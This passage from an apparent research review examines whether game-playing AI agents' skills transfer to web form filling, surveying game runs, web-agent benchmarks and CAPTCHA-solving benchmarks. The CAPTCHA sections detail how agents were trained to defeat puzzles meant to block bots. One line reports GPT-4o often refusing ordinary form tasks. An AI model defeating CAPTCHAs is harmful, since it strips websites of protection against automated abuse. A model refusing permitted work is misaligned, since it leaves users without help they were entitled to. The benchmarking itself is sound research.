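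Performance also varied from game to game, with some rather clumsy moments, according to the Japanese games press (Kaneko (2026), in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も*).

### How much help, and how many attempts?

Lumine 2 receives a prompt for each game as well as a task instruction. The prompt would help very little if it only named the game, but a page of tips would be closer to the tutorials ByteDance gave Game-TARS.

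Faisal describes Lumine 2 as finishing Cyberpunk 2077 entirely on its own. Zou's abstract doesn't mention human help, but it doesn't rule it out. This matters because helping the model past a single locked door could save a playthrough that would otherwise have ended there.

The published material also gives no success rates for individual games and no retry counts, Faisal notes, so the 23.7-hour run could be a first attempt, a typical one or the best of many. Finishing several different long games makes a pure fluke unlikely, but the success rate for each game could still fall anywhere in a wide range.

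It's also unclear how much each part of the training contributed. Before any game training, Qwen3.5-9B rarely completed even the short Minecraft tasks in *Player-1*, so it would almost certainly not have finished Cyberpunk 2077. Some of Lumine 2's ability must therefore come from its 10,000 hours of play. But as with SIMA 2, nobody has shown whether the improvement came from the variety of games or mainly from practice with the controls.

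Outsiders can investigate this themselves because the team has released the model's weights, its training recipe and 8,788 hours of gameplay data. They can't do the same with SIMA 2 or Game-TARS. Starting the same unseen game ten times, with the full prompt and then with a one-line prompt, would answer several of the open questions. Retraining the model without the action games would be far more expensive, since the original training used 256 data-centre graphics cards.

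### Memory as the main limit

Zou concludes that Lumine 2 is no longer limited mainly by low-level control, such as steering, aiming and timing key presses. Its recurring failures suggest weaknesses in remembering what it has seen and read, and in learning from context.

The two problems are connected because Lumine 2's weights don't change while it plays, so anything it learns about a new game has to fit in its memory. Suppose a character explains in the first hour that a certain enemy is vulnerable only from behind. A person would still remember this an hour later, but by then the explanation has long since dropped out of both of the agent's histories, and the agent has to rediscover it unless it has kept repeating the point in its reasoning.

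The SIMA team also named short memory as one of its agent's main weaknesses, but it listed precise control as well. Lumine 2's training was far more varied, which may explain the difference. Control could still be the main problem in a game with controls unlike those of the 134 training games.

The conclusion comes from looking at failures, which can suggest a likely cause but does little to confirm it. A direct test would be to give the same agent a longer memory and see whether those failures became rarer.

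### Four Gemini agents and a dragon

The Gemini 4 Argon agents that beat Minecraft in October 2026 had the kind of lasting memory that Lumine 2 lacks. Each agent kept private notes, could write to a memory shared by the team, and could send messages through the game's chat.

Their instructions about the game were a single paragraph that began "The objective is to defeat the Ender Dragon" and left the strategy to them. They also had documentation for the Mineflayer library and general working instructions, such as to check the result of each action and to record lessons. Faldor and colleagues gave them no plan, roles or game-specific tools.

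Defeating the dragon takes a long chain of steps, each depending on earlier ones. The player must use a portal to a second dimension, the Nether, to collect the ingredients for items called Eyes of Ender. Twelve of these activate another portal, hidden underground, which leads to the dragon.

| Time into the run | Progress |
|---|---|
| 1 h 42 min | The team lights a portal to the Nether |
| About 5½ h | It has 15 ender pearls, one of the two ingredients |
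| 10 h 46 min | One agent calculates where the underground portal must be |
| 13 h 17 min | The team activates that portal |
| About 21 h | One agent works out how to destroy the crystals that heal the dragon |
| 27 h 14 min | The dragon dies |

The calculation in the eleventh hour of play is an example of what the agents could do without step-by-step instructions. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the underground portal, so one agent threw two from different places, recorded their directions and worked out where the lines crossed. The estimated location was over a kilometre from the team's village and was off by 43 metres.

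The agents also kept using what they learned from experience. Nineteen minutes into the run, one of them warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items. A small function that fixed the problem later appeared in 655 programs, written by all four agents. After a monster's fireball destroyed some valuable items, they posted rules to prevent it from happening again.

However, the four characters died 605 times during the run, about once every 11 minutes each, and 22% of the programs ended in an error. The agents could keep going despite these failures because dead characters come back to life and because they played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage.

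### What the agents already knew about Minecraft

Many online guides explain how to reach and kill the Ender Dragon, and Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. The agents could also search the web, although there is no sign in the records that their programs or chat drew on web searches. They didn't have to work out the order of the steps from scratch, so the run is much better evidence that they could carry out a known plan than that they could devise one in an unfamiliar game.

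Almost every guide explains that the crystals heal the dragon, yet the team took nearly eight hours after activating the portal to find a workable way to destroy them. An agent that knows a fact from text evidently won't always use it at the right moment.

Mineflayer also removed most of the visual difficulty. It gave the agents exact information about nearby blocks and creatures, including blocks hidden behind solid rock, and a plugin planned routes around obstacles. To mine iron, an agent could request the coordinates of all the ore within 16 blocks and walk to it. A player using the screen would have to look for the ore. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from pixels remains much harder.

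There is unusually good evidence that the run happened as described. The server log records the victory, and the researchers kept every program and chat message. There was no human input, and a fifth agent watched for cheating without playing. Faldor and colleagues state that this was the first launch they tried, which rules out picking the best of many runs. With one success in one attempt, though, the true success rate could be as low as 5%. The run cost about $520 at list prices, so ten runs would be affordable.

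Two community projects had already reported killing the dragon with other models, which makes this victory less likely to be a fluke. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. The other used a fixed map on Peaceful difficulty, where hostile monsters mostly don't appear. Because the projects had different kinds of help, their successes can't be combined with this one to calculate a success rate.

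### Pixels against programs

The playthroughs of Lumine 2 and the Gemini team took similar amounts of time but tested very different things.

| | Lumine 2 | Gemini 4 Argon team |
|---|---|---|
| Text cue | A prompt for each game and a task instruction, plus the game's own prompts | One paragraph stating the goal, plus general working instructions and software documentation |
| What it observes | Screenshots | Text with exact positions, inventory and surroundings |
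| How it acts | A keyboard or mouse action every 200 milliseconds | Programs, typically running for about half a minute |
| Training on games | Over 10,000 hours of recorded play | None specific to Minecraft |
| How new the world was | Familiar games, an unseen expansion and 14 unseen games | A newly generated map in a very well-known game |
| Attempts | Number not given | One, the first launch |

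The Gemini run is the stronger evidence that a short text cue is enough, because Minecraft doesn't lead players from one objective to the next as Cyberpunk 2077 does. Lumine 2 is much more relevant to the claim that skill carries over between 3D worlds, since the Gemini agents hadn't practised in other games and so had no game skills to transfer. They used general coding ability to act in a 3D world, whereas the claim about web pages is that skill transfers from 3D worlds to the web.

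Each interface suits different games. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) compares Lumine with Buddy, an agent that mostly reads a game's internal state and is easy to assemble from existing models. Lumine needs a specially trained model but has the advantage in games that depend on fast timing and reactions. The paper also describes Cradle, a forerunner of Lumine that uses ordinary models with screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse, as essentially a computer-use system that plays games. Cradle completed a main-story mission of about an hour in Red Dead Redemption 2, though not in real time, so some long play was possible even without special training on games.

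Of the two, only Lumine 2 uses the same interface as a person filling in a form. It sends key presses and mouse movements to the whole operating system, not just the game's window, and its documentation recommends running it on a separate machine without personal data. It is therefore technically possible to open a browser and ask it to fill in a form. But Local Model Watch found no figures for any task outside games, and after 10,000 hours of learning to move a camera, the model might need some relearning even to click on the right box.

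## Benchmarks of web tasks and form filling

Most of what researchers know about agents on web pages comes from agents trained on web pages. These agents' results show which skills a form requires and how good current models are. They also set the baseline that an agent trained in 3D worlds would have to improve on.

### What a web task demands

Suppose a user gives an agent two cities, a travel date and a maximum price, and tells it to find a flight and fill in the booking form. As with the three-field form described earlier, the agent has to click, type, check its entries and submit. It also has to:

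- find the right fields, even if the user wrote "leaving from Leeds" and the box says "Origin"
- pick a match from the list that drops down as it types
- choose the date in a small calendar, which may mean paging forward several months
- drag a slider to the maximum price and let go at the right point
- notice when the site rejects an entry, then go back and correct it

Finding the right field can take some judgement. In *FormFactory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of job sites that read an applicant's CV and enter an internship as full-time employment, which misrepresents the applicant even though the text is correct.

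Small error rates also add up over a long form. If an agent gets each of $n$ fields right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it fills in the whole form correctly with probability

$$p^n$$

An agent that fills each field correctly with probability $p = 0.98$ would complete only 67% of 20-field forms without a mistake, assuming errors are independent.

### Page code and pixels

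A browser builds each page from code that lists its boxes, buttons and labels. Some agents read this code, while others see only a screenshot. An agent that reads the code may find the email box simply by looking for an entry called "email", and it may be able to set the value without using the mouse.

Xu, Kordi and colleagues (2025), in *Tur[k]ingBench*, tested models on 158 pages that people had originally filled in for pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with an average of 15.6 fields per page. A model could either send a command to change a named field or click on a position and type. GPT-4 did much better than chance with both methods but fell well short of the estimated best possible score. The researchers also gave the models a list of the fields to fill in, which a person wouldn't need but which saves a model some searching.

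A web page's code can reveal the answer to a visual task. One exercise in MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, has the agent copy the text of a simple CAPTCHA, but the same text appears in the page's code, so an agent can pass by reading the code instead of the image.

Agents that see only the screen are the better comparison for the claim about 3D worlds, because playing from pixels gives an agent practice at finding things in pictures, which is of little use for reading a list of boxes.

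### World of Bits and MiniWoB

*World of Bits* (2017) introduced two kinds of web test. The first, MiniWoB, consisted of small artificial pages, each with a short exercise. For the second, crowdworkers wrote questions that could be answered on real websites and recorded themselves answering them with a keyboard and mouse. The researchers saved the data sent between browser and website so that they could replay an approximate copy of the site offline.

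Agents trained by imitation and reinforcement learning completed a range of these tasks, but early results were weak. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original project collected only 17 hours of human demonstrations, and that agents trained by imitation alone solved 5% more tasks than an agent acting at random.

Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind tried the same approach with far more data. They paid 77 people to record 2.4 million demonstrations (about 6,300 hours) of the 104 tasks in MiniWoB++, which extends MiniWoB. The tasks ranged from clicking a button to filling in a flight-booking form. The agent received a small screenshot, the instruction and the page code, and they trained it with imitation and reinforcement learning at the same time.

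The agent's average score matched that of people, but it scored zero on two tasks. In one of these, it had to repeat a sequence of button presses, but it looked at the screen only about twice a second and often missed a press. With a thousandth of the demonstrations, adding imitation to reinforcement learning did not improve the results.

The experiment also tested for transfer. The researchers trained one agent on all 104 tasks and a separate agent on each task alone. For the same amount of practice on a given task, the agent that had also practised the others did much better. This is transfer in the strict sense, but only between web tasks. The researchers ran each version only once and didn't test the agent on a task it had never practised.

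The agent's performance fell by 75% without the page code. Removing the screenshot hurt performance less, even in tasks that involved shapes and lines, because the code described those too. The agent's results are therefore weak evidence of how much practice in seeing and pointing would help.

Humphreys and colleagues cite recent work in simulated 3D worlds as an example of how capable an agent can become by learning from human data. They used the same general method but describe training only on web tasks. The method's success in both settings doesn't show that an agent's skills transfer from one to the other.

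### A benchmark made of forms

FormFactory is a benchmark specifically for form filling, with 25 forms, including a loan application, a bug report and a consent form for surgery, and 50 sets of answers for each form. The model receives a document, such as a CV, and has to transfer the information to the form. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested six general models without training them further on forms.

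They scored the clicks and the values separately. Over whole forms, the results were as follows.

| Model | Clicks in the right place | Correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 1.1% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 70.7% |
| Grok 3 | 0.0% | 70.7% |
| Doubao-vision-pro-32k | 0.0% | 64.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0% | 58.0% |

Most of the models gave the right values but clicked in the wrong places. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right value for 99.7% of dates but didn't click on a single date field correctly. The models did best on large description boxes, where an imprecise click can still land inside. GPT-4o scored low on values because it often refused to do the task.

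Li and colleagues point out that these models hadn't learned to predict exact positions on a screen. The test also made clicking harder than necessary, because a model had to write all its clicks and keystrokes for a page at once, without seeing where the first click had landed. The agent in the form-filling example at the start takes a new screenshot after acting, so it can correct itself.

We can infer very little about current models from these scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, lists filling in online forms as one of the model's uses and includes a demonstration with Form 1040, the US income tax return. A demonstration doesn't provide a success rate, but a model that missed almost every box couldn't have produced it. FormFactory is still useful for showing that knowing the answers and pointing accurately are separate abilities, and that a single score may not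 show which one a model lacks.

### Simplified pages, copies and live sites

An artificial page like those in MiniWoB++ has a few large elements and a scripted instruction, and a program can check the result exactly. A live site has menus, advertisements and pop-ups, and its content changes. For example, a shop may show different products on each visit, so a sequence of clicks that worked before can fail.

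Copies of real sites fall between the two. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) saved the traffic of real websites and replayed it, much as *World of Bits* did nine years earlier, and had a language model generate further sites. They used thousands of these copies for reinforcement learning. Their model, Weblica-8B, beat other open models of similar size on several web benchmarks and needed fewer steps.

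WebArena tests agents on working sites built to resemble real shops, forums and other services. *WorkArena* (2024) reports early WebArena scores of 14% for an agent based on GPT-4 and 78% for people. By April 2026, the best model had also reached 78%, according to *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026), but the same paper puts performance at only about 20% on professional interfaces with dense layouts that require specialist judgement.

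Testing agents on recorded pages is safer still. In *RealWebAssist*, Ye, Shi and colleagues had ten people tell an assistant what to do on 66 real websites, and collected 1,885 of their instructions. Many were short and depended on what had come before, such as one to go back and select the item to the right. Such instructions test brief text cues more naturally than fully specified tasks do. To score an agent, the researchers show it a recorded page and check whether it picks a correct place to click. Because the click doesn't change anything, the test can't measure whether the agent would notice a mistake and recover.

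Live sites allow for recovery, but they make tests hard to repeat. When the MiniWeb researchers, whose work appears below, ran WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on live sites, they had to leave out 107 that were no longer possible or that their network blocked.

### WebGym: 292,092 training tasks

In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on live sites at a much larger scale. They gathered tasks from ten existing collections and had GPT-4o list the facts that a correct result must satisfy. They then made easier versions of hard tasks by keeping only part of the list. If the full task is to find a concert by a prize-winning pianist and report nine details about it, an easier version might require only three details about the pianist. An agent that fails the full task can still earn a reward to learn from on the easier one, which reduces the sparse-reward problem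 that held back Universe.

The training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. The test set has 1,167 tasks, each from a different website, and the researchers removed every training task on those sites. By the categories in the earlier table on what counts as new, the test uses new environments with a familiar kind of interface.

The agent sees screenshots and acts by clicking, typing and similar operations. It started as Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model.

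| Agent | Success on unseen websites |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 26.2% |
| Agent based on GPT-4o | 27.1% |
| Agent based on GPT-5-Thinking | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on WebGym | 42.9% |

The rise from 26.2% to 42.9% is strong evidence of transfer between websites, because the comparison uses the same model before and after training, and 1,167 tasks are enough to rule out luck. In one example, the untrained agent repeated the same action, while the trained one found a product code and finished the task. The trained model in *InfiniteWeb* improved similarly, by persisting.

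The result is weaker evidence about form filling, because the examples that Bai and colleagues give mostly involve finding and reporting information, which requires searching and scrolling more than careful data entry. About 80% of the training tasks are also easy, with at most three facts to check.

### MiniWeb: which skills are missing?

A success rate for whole tasks doesn't show which step went wrong. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, October 2026) introduced MiniWeb, a miniature web of 65 linked websites with 369 tasks written by people, to identify the steps that fail. The researchers broke the tasks into 37 primitives, small interactions that recur on many sites, such as filtering a list with a slider or editing a spreadsheet cell. One primitive is reporting an answer, and the other 36 involve operating the page.

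To choose the primitives, they first had Claude Opus 4.8 label 15,700 tasks from four earlier benchmarks. Only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging, and none involved drawing, uploading a file or editing a spreadsheet cell. An agent could therefore score very well on those benchmarks even if it could barely work a slider.

The evaluation covered ten open models with between four and nine billion weights, including four general vision-language models and six specially trained for web or computer use. A task counted as successful only if the agent got every required primitive right. The figures are averages for each group.

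| | Text entry | Form transactions | Dragging and gestures | Whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four general models | 45.3% | 48.5% | 18.0% | 44.4% |
| Six specialised agents | 53.3% | 39.5% | 9.0% | 35.3% |

Dragging was the weakest skill for all ten agents. Overall, they succeeded at it 12.4% of the time, compared with 38.0% for the next weakest group of skills, which involves things outside the page, such as files. In 72% of the failures, the agent reached the right slider or drawing area and then went wrong during the gesture or just after it. Agents that set a slider correctly often used the arrow keys or typed the number instead of dragging it.

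The specialised agents were better at typing than the general models but worse at dragging. Pham-Dinh and colleagues suggest that training on whole web tasks gives agents plenty of practice at common interactions and very little at rare ones. That is plausible because the earlier benchmarks seldom involve dragging, but the evidence that the two groups differ at dragging is weak. MiniWeb has only 17 dragging tasks, 11 with sliders and six with signatures. The percentages correspond to about 12 successes in 68 attempts for the general models and 9 in 102 for the specialised ones. The general models also ran in a different program, which could account for some of the difference.

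Dragging is probably the web skill most similar to controlling a game. The web agents usually planned the whole drag from one screenshot and saw the resulting value only after letting go. A game agent turning towards a campfire sees a new frame after each small movement and corrects its aim. An agent that has learned to do this might also move a slider in small steps, checking the value after each one. MiniWeb doesn't test this, and an agent used to steering a camera would still have to learn to locate the cursor.

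### Better at the parts, no better at the whole

The researchers then tried to fix the weaknesses by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, one of the general models, on 3,128 short recordings they had generated, almost all of a single primitive. They kept 13 of the sites out of training.

On those 13 sites, the model's success rate on single primitives rose from 55.3% to 80.3%, and it improved in every group of skills it had practised. Its success rate on whole tasks was essentially unchanged (38.7% to 39.2%), and it got worse on three other benchmarks.

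The trained model had learned to stop too early. Its practice episodes mostly ended after one interaction, and each instruction named the interaction to perform. A real task might require the agent to search for coffee, set the minimum rating to four stars and open a certain café. The model would do one part and stop. Preventing it from stopping wasn't enough to solve the problem, so it had also failed to learn how to get from one step to the next.

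Adding a planner helped. The planner, an untrained copy of Qwen3.5-4B, looked at the page and chose the next step, and a second copy, called the executor, carried it out. The table shows success on whole tasks.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | MiniWeb, new sites | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 38.7% | 27.1% | 45.5% | 17.9% |
| Single agent, after practice | 39.2% | 20.3% | 32.8% | 8.6% |
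| Planner with untrained executor | 45.2% | 30.7% | 59.9% | 21.8% |
| Planner with practised executor | 58.1% | 36.4% | 65.5% | 33.9% |

On the new MiniWeb sites, planning alone added 6.5 points, and the practised executor added another 12.9. The single agent couldn't make use of the same practice. An executor trained on the same amount of data from whole tasks reached only 47.8% on the new sites, so the gain did not come only from training on more web data.

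Success on longer tasks depends heavily on how reliably an agent completes each step. The ten original agents succeeded at 62% of tasks with one primitive, and their success rate on longer tasks stayed within 3.8 percentage points of $0.62^n$, where $n$ is the number of primitives. By this formula, they would complete about 24% of tasks with three primitives. Raising the success rate for each step to 80% would roughly double that to 51%, provided the agents did not stop early.

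Given this finding, a good study of transfer from 3D worlds would need to measure both single skills, such as dragging, and performance on whole forms. If games taught an agent to drag accurately, its score on whole forms might still not change, and a researcher who looked only at that score would wrongly conclude that nothing had transferred. A researcher who tested only dragging could wrongly conclude that games improve form filling.

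MiniWeb also has limits. Pham-Dinh and colleagues didn't test the leading closed models because of the cost, and 62 held-out tasks leave a margin of error of several points either way. Small models may gain more from a separate planner than large ones.

### How good the leading models are now

Developers of the strongest models mostly report results on OSWorld, which tests agents in ordinary desktop software and the browser. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026) describes the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, as 369 tasks that the benchmark's maintainers run under consistent conditions.

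R&D World (2026) collected the developers' OSWorld-Verified scores in June. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 85.0%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that on the maintainers' own board in August, Fable 5 led the models that used neither code nor an extra text description of the screen, with 86.0%. An agent called Intelligence-Indeed led the full board with 90.2%. Scores this high leave little room to tell models apart.

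OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Epoch AI describes it as 108 long tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Graders check each task against many checkpoints, and results can be reported as partial scores or as the share of tasks completed in full. Steel.dev, which tracks the results, lists partial scores above 75%, but the highest full-completion rate is 32.0%, by the model Muse Spark 1.3.

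OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% and takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are almost certainly partial scores, given how low the full completion rates are. The distinction matters for forms because an agent that gets 19 of 20 fields right would score 95% in partial credit but still leave a mistake in the form.

Steel.dev also warns against comparing scores from different companies. The benchmark's tasks and grading changed between releases, OpenAI used a subset that works offline, and Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading when it tested Fable 5.1. The comparison between Astra and Sol is more reliable because the same company tested both.

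The scores from August and September probably understate what the best models can do in December, because newer models came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists better computer use among the improvements, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists better vision.

### What these agents trained on

These results do not measure transfer from 3D worlds, because no experiment varied the amount of 3D training. The table lists what is known about each agent's training.

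| Agent | Training for web or computer use | 3D worlds in that training |
|---|---|---|
| Humphreys and colleagues' agent | 2.4 million human demonstrations and reinforcement learning on 104 small web tasks | None |
| Weblica-8B | Reinforcement learning on copied and generated websites | None |
| WebGym's Qwen3-VL-8B | Reinforcement learning on live websites | None |
| MiniWeb's Qwen3.5-4B | 3,128 short recordings from artificial websites, plus variations on them | None |
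| Models tested on FormFactory | No additional training for the test | Does not apply |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 | Developers' own training, not fully disclosed | Unknown |

All of these agents except Humphreys and colleagues' start from models pretrained on large collections of text and usually images, which may well include pictures of 3D games and guides to playing them. But the base models have that background before their web training begins, so it can't explain a gain from that training, such as WebGym's.

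There is direct evidence that developers train the leading models on the kind of software they test them on. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes turning real tasks in contract-management software into material for training and evaluation. If a later OpenAI model fills in contract forms well, this training is the obvious explanation.

High scores in two areas don't show that skill in one helped with the other. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can fill in a tax form and, with OpenAI's harness, play the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly. Most likely a stronger base model improved both, but the scores would look the same if skill at games had helped with the form, or if skill at forms had helped with the games.

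MiniWeb supplies part of what a proper test would need. Its best-scoring agent was Qwen3.5-9B, which completed 54.7% of the tasks without further training. The *Player-1* and Lumine 2 teams built their game agents from this model. Running Lumine 2 on the 369 MiniWeb tasks, in the program the researchers used for Qwen3.5-9B, would provide the two scores needed to measure transfer, one with game training and one without. A score clearly above 54.7% would be the first sign that game training had helped, provided the game recordings contained no web pages. A lower score would be harder to interpret, since the agent might have kept its knowledge of web pages and lost only the habit of answering in the required format.

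## Benchmarks of CAPTCHA solving

An agent can fill in every field of a web form correctly and still fail on the CAPTCHA at the end. Most web benchmarks leave out CAPTCHAs. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaptchaArena* that Online-Mind2Web, for example, excludes websites that use them. High scores on web tasks are therefore weak evidence that an agent can solve CAPTCHAs, and researchers have built separate tests for this.

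### What each kind of puzzle tests

The earliest CAPTCHAs showed distorted text that people could read but software couldn't. Once software could read this text, designers turned to puzzles that also require the user to interpret a picture or move the mouse precisely.

| Kind | What the user does | Main ability tested |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | Types warped letters shown on a noisy background | Reading unclear characters |
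| Picture grid | Selects every tile that shows, say, a crosswalk | Recognising objects in varied photographs |
| Slider | Drags a handle until a puzzle piece fits its gap | Judging a distance and controlling a continuous movement |
| Rotation | Turns a picture until it faces a given direction | Comparing orientations |
| Spatial puzzle | Works out, for example, which cube a flat net folds into | Inferring a 3D layout from a flat picture |

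Some designs combine several abilities. A puzzle that asks for the total shown on a scattered set of dice requires recognition, counting and arithmetic.

### Why acting is harder than naming

The Place Dot puzzle requires a model to click on the end of a path, whereas a test made of questions about pictures would only require it to say where the path ends. CaptchaArena's version accepts only clicks within 12.5 pixels of the right spot. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 failed at Place Dot because it kept clicking near the middle of the path, even though it had worked out that the dot belonged at the end.

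Each action also changes the page. After dragging a slider, the agent has to look again to see whether the piece fits, correct it if necessary and then submit. One mistake usually fails the whole puzzle, so small error rates at each step add up, as they do on a long form.

Lenient scoring can make an agent's clicks seem more accurate than they are. In Pick Area, the agent has to click inside the largest region of a picture divided by curved lines. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the ByteDance agent that also did badly on GameWorld, solved 33.0% of these puzzles. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the same clicks, accepting any inside a rectangle drawn around the region, its score rose to 77.5%.

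### Open CaptchaWorld

Luo and colleagues collected 225 puzzles of 20 types, including sliders, rotation, counting and clicking icons in order. They left out distorted text and plain picture classification because simple recognition software can already solve them. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, based on o3, solved 40.0%, and agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25.0%.

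Each run included one puzzle of each type, so each puzzle counted for about five percentage points. The gap between people and agents is far too large to be luck, but o3's lead over the next two models is only about three puzzles.

Browser Use, the program the agents worked through, probably lowered their scores too. It often has the model choose from a list of the page's elements instead of pointing at the screen. Zhang and colleagues note that it can't make some of the fine movements that CAPTCHAs require. It also gives the model text that can mislead it. In one failure, o3 relied on image filenames and page code instead of comparing the pictures.

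These models date from 2025, and the 40.0% is no guide to what agents can do now.

### CaptchaArena: 50,000 puzzles for practice

Zhang and colleagues used the same 20 types but generated 2,500 puzzles of each, most of them for training. Their agents see only screenshots and can click, type, drag or hold down the mouse button. For every puzzle, a program ran the stored solution in a real browser, and the researchers kept the puzzle only if the page accepted the answer. They used the recordings of these accepted runs as demonstrations.

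They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, the base model of *Player-1* and Lumine 2, on demonstrations from 12,000 puzzles, to which another model had added written reasoning. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, where most of the reward came from the page's own check of the answer. The table gives results on 4,000 test puzzles.

| Solver | Solved at the first attempt | Attempts that ended in a submitted answer |
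|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 11.4% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, untrained | 11.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.4% | 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.6% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.2% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after supervised training | 70.5% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after reinforcement learning | 71.7% | 97.9% |
| People | 94.1% | Not reported |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training data and practice matter more than scale alone for solving CAPTCHAs. After practice, a model with nine billion weights overtook much larger closed models. Untrained models three or four times its size did no better than it had before practice. Newer closed models have since come out, so the trained agent's narrow lead may already be gone.

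The right-hand column complicates the conclusion about scale. Four of the 20 types submit the answer automatically, and the untrained 9B model averaged 56.6% on those. It never scored above 0.5% on any of the other 16, where the agent has to press a button. The two larger models had the same problem. Because the page hardly ever checked their answers, their scores can't show whether a larger model is better at seeing or reasoning.

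The harness may also be partly at fault. On Open CaptchaWorld, Zhang and colleagues measured the untrained 9B model at 9.8%. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured it at 26.9% on nearly the same puzzles, but they used the model's own computer-use program and allowed 50 steps rather than 15.

Supervised training taught the 9B model more than just to submit an answer. When it submitted one, it was right about 73% of the time, while GPT-5.4 submitted nearly every time and solved only about half the puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right about 80% of the time when it submitted, although it may not have submitted answers to the hardest puzzles.

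### Where the trained agent still fails

The trained agent matched or beat people on several CAPTCHA types, including selecting a named object and adding up darts on a board. Four other types account for about three fifths of its remaining gap with human performance.

| Type | Trained agent | Best closed model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place Dot | 20.1% | 88.5% | 100% |
| Slide Puzzle | 43.9% | 40.0% | 99.5% |
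| Patch Select (mark every cell an object occupies) | 10.4% | 12.5% | 73.5% |
| Dice Count | 7.3% | 22.5% | 83.0% |

The slider result fits MiniWeb's finding that web agents are weak at dragging. The trained agent solved 87.4% of the slider puzzles at least once in five attempts, so it could make the movement but not reliably. In one example, UI-TARS made nine drags of 6 to 18 pixels and stopped before the piece reached the gap. Small drags evidently help only if the agent keeps checking and continues until it has finished.

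Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaAgent*, found similar weak points with a different approach. Their system lists the objects in the picture and how they relate before it acts, so it has to commit to a definite count. On one set of puzzles, it scored 9.2 to 12.3 points higher than an earlier solver across three base models. Exact counting, continuous geometry and carrying out steps in order remained difficult.

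The CaptchaArena agent's skill is also rather narrow. After reinforcement learning, it solved 51.0% of puzzles on Open CaptchaWorld, which has the same 20 types with different pictures and layouts. On one type, spotting animals with mismatched heads and bodies, its accuracy fell from 85.7% on CaptchaArena to 16.7% on Open CaptchaWorld. That comparison includes only 30 Open CaptchaWorld puzzles, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy fell much less on finding a picture of the same class of object, from 98.5% to 94.7%.

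Zhang and colleagues then tried the agent on Halligan, a collection of 2,600 puzzles derived from real websites. The puzzles are of 26 types, none of which was in the agent's training. The model solved 0.9% of them before training, 13.6% after supervised training, and 20.0% after reinforcement learning. Three types accounted for about 70% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The rise from 0.9% is transfer in the strict sense, but the agent is still far from a general CAPTCHA solver.

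### From generated puzzles to collected ones

Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, had already run a similar test in March. They wrote a program that generates seven types of puzzle, including distorted text, sliders and picture grids, and varies the colours, fonts and layout each time. They used these puzzles to train models called ReCAP, then tested the models on the 26 Halligan types without training them on any of those puzzles.

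The training set had about 150,000 successful solutions and 10,000 corrections of failed attempts. It also had about 73,000 examples of ordinary computer use, to keep the models from losing their other skills. The table shows the versions built on Qwen3-VL's Instruct models. The figures for collected puzzles are averages over the 26 types.

| Model | Generated puzzles, before training | Generated puzzles, after | Collected puzzles, before training | Collected puzzles, after |
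|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 24.7% | 78.6% | 28.2% | 42.7% |
| 32 billion weights | 39.3% | 84.2% | 31.3% | 42.7% |

Training on generated puzzles raised success on collected ones by 14.5 points for the smaller model and 11.4 for the larger. The gains on new puzzles from the generator were much larger. The larger model's advantage also disappeared on the collected puzzles, where both trained models had the same average.

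Results varied widely across CAPTCHA types. The smaller model improved on 17 types and got worse on nine. It went from 0% to 68% on one slider type, and from 0% to 21% on a rotation type, although none of the generated puzzles required it to rotate anything. Five types from a single provider accounted for about three fifths of its net gain. It gained much less on distorted text, which the untrained model could already read fairly well, and on one text type it dropped from 81% to 74%.

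General models did about as well without this training. GPT-5.4 averaged about 41% on the collected puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash about 46%. These scores aren't comparable with the 20.0% in the CaptchaArena work because the two teams used different base models and programs, and their untrained models already differed widely, scoring 28.2% and 0.9%.

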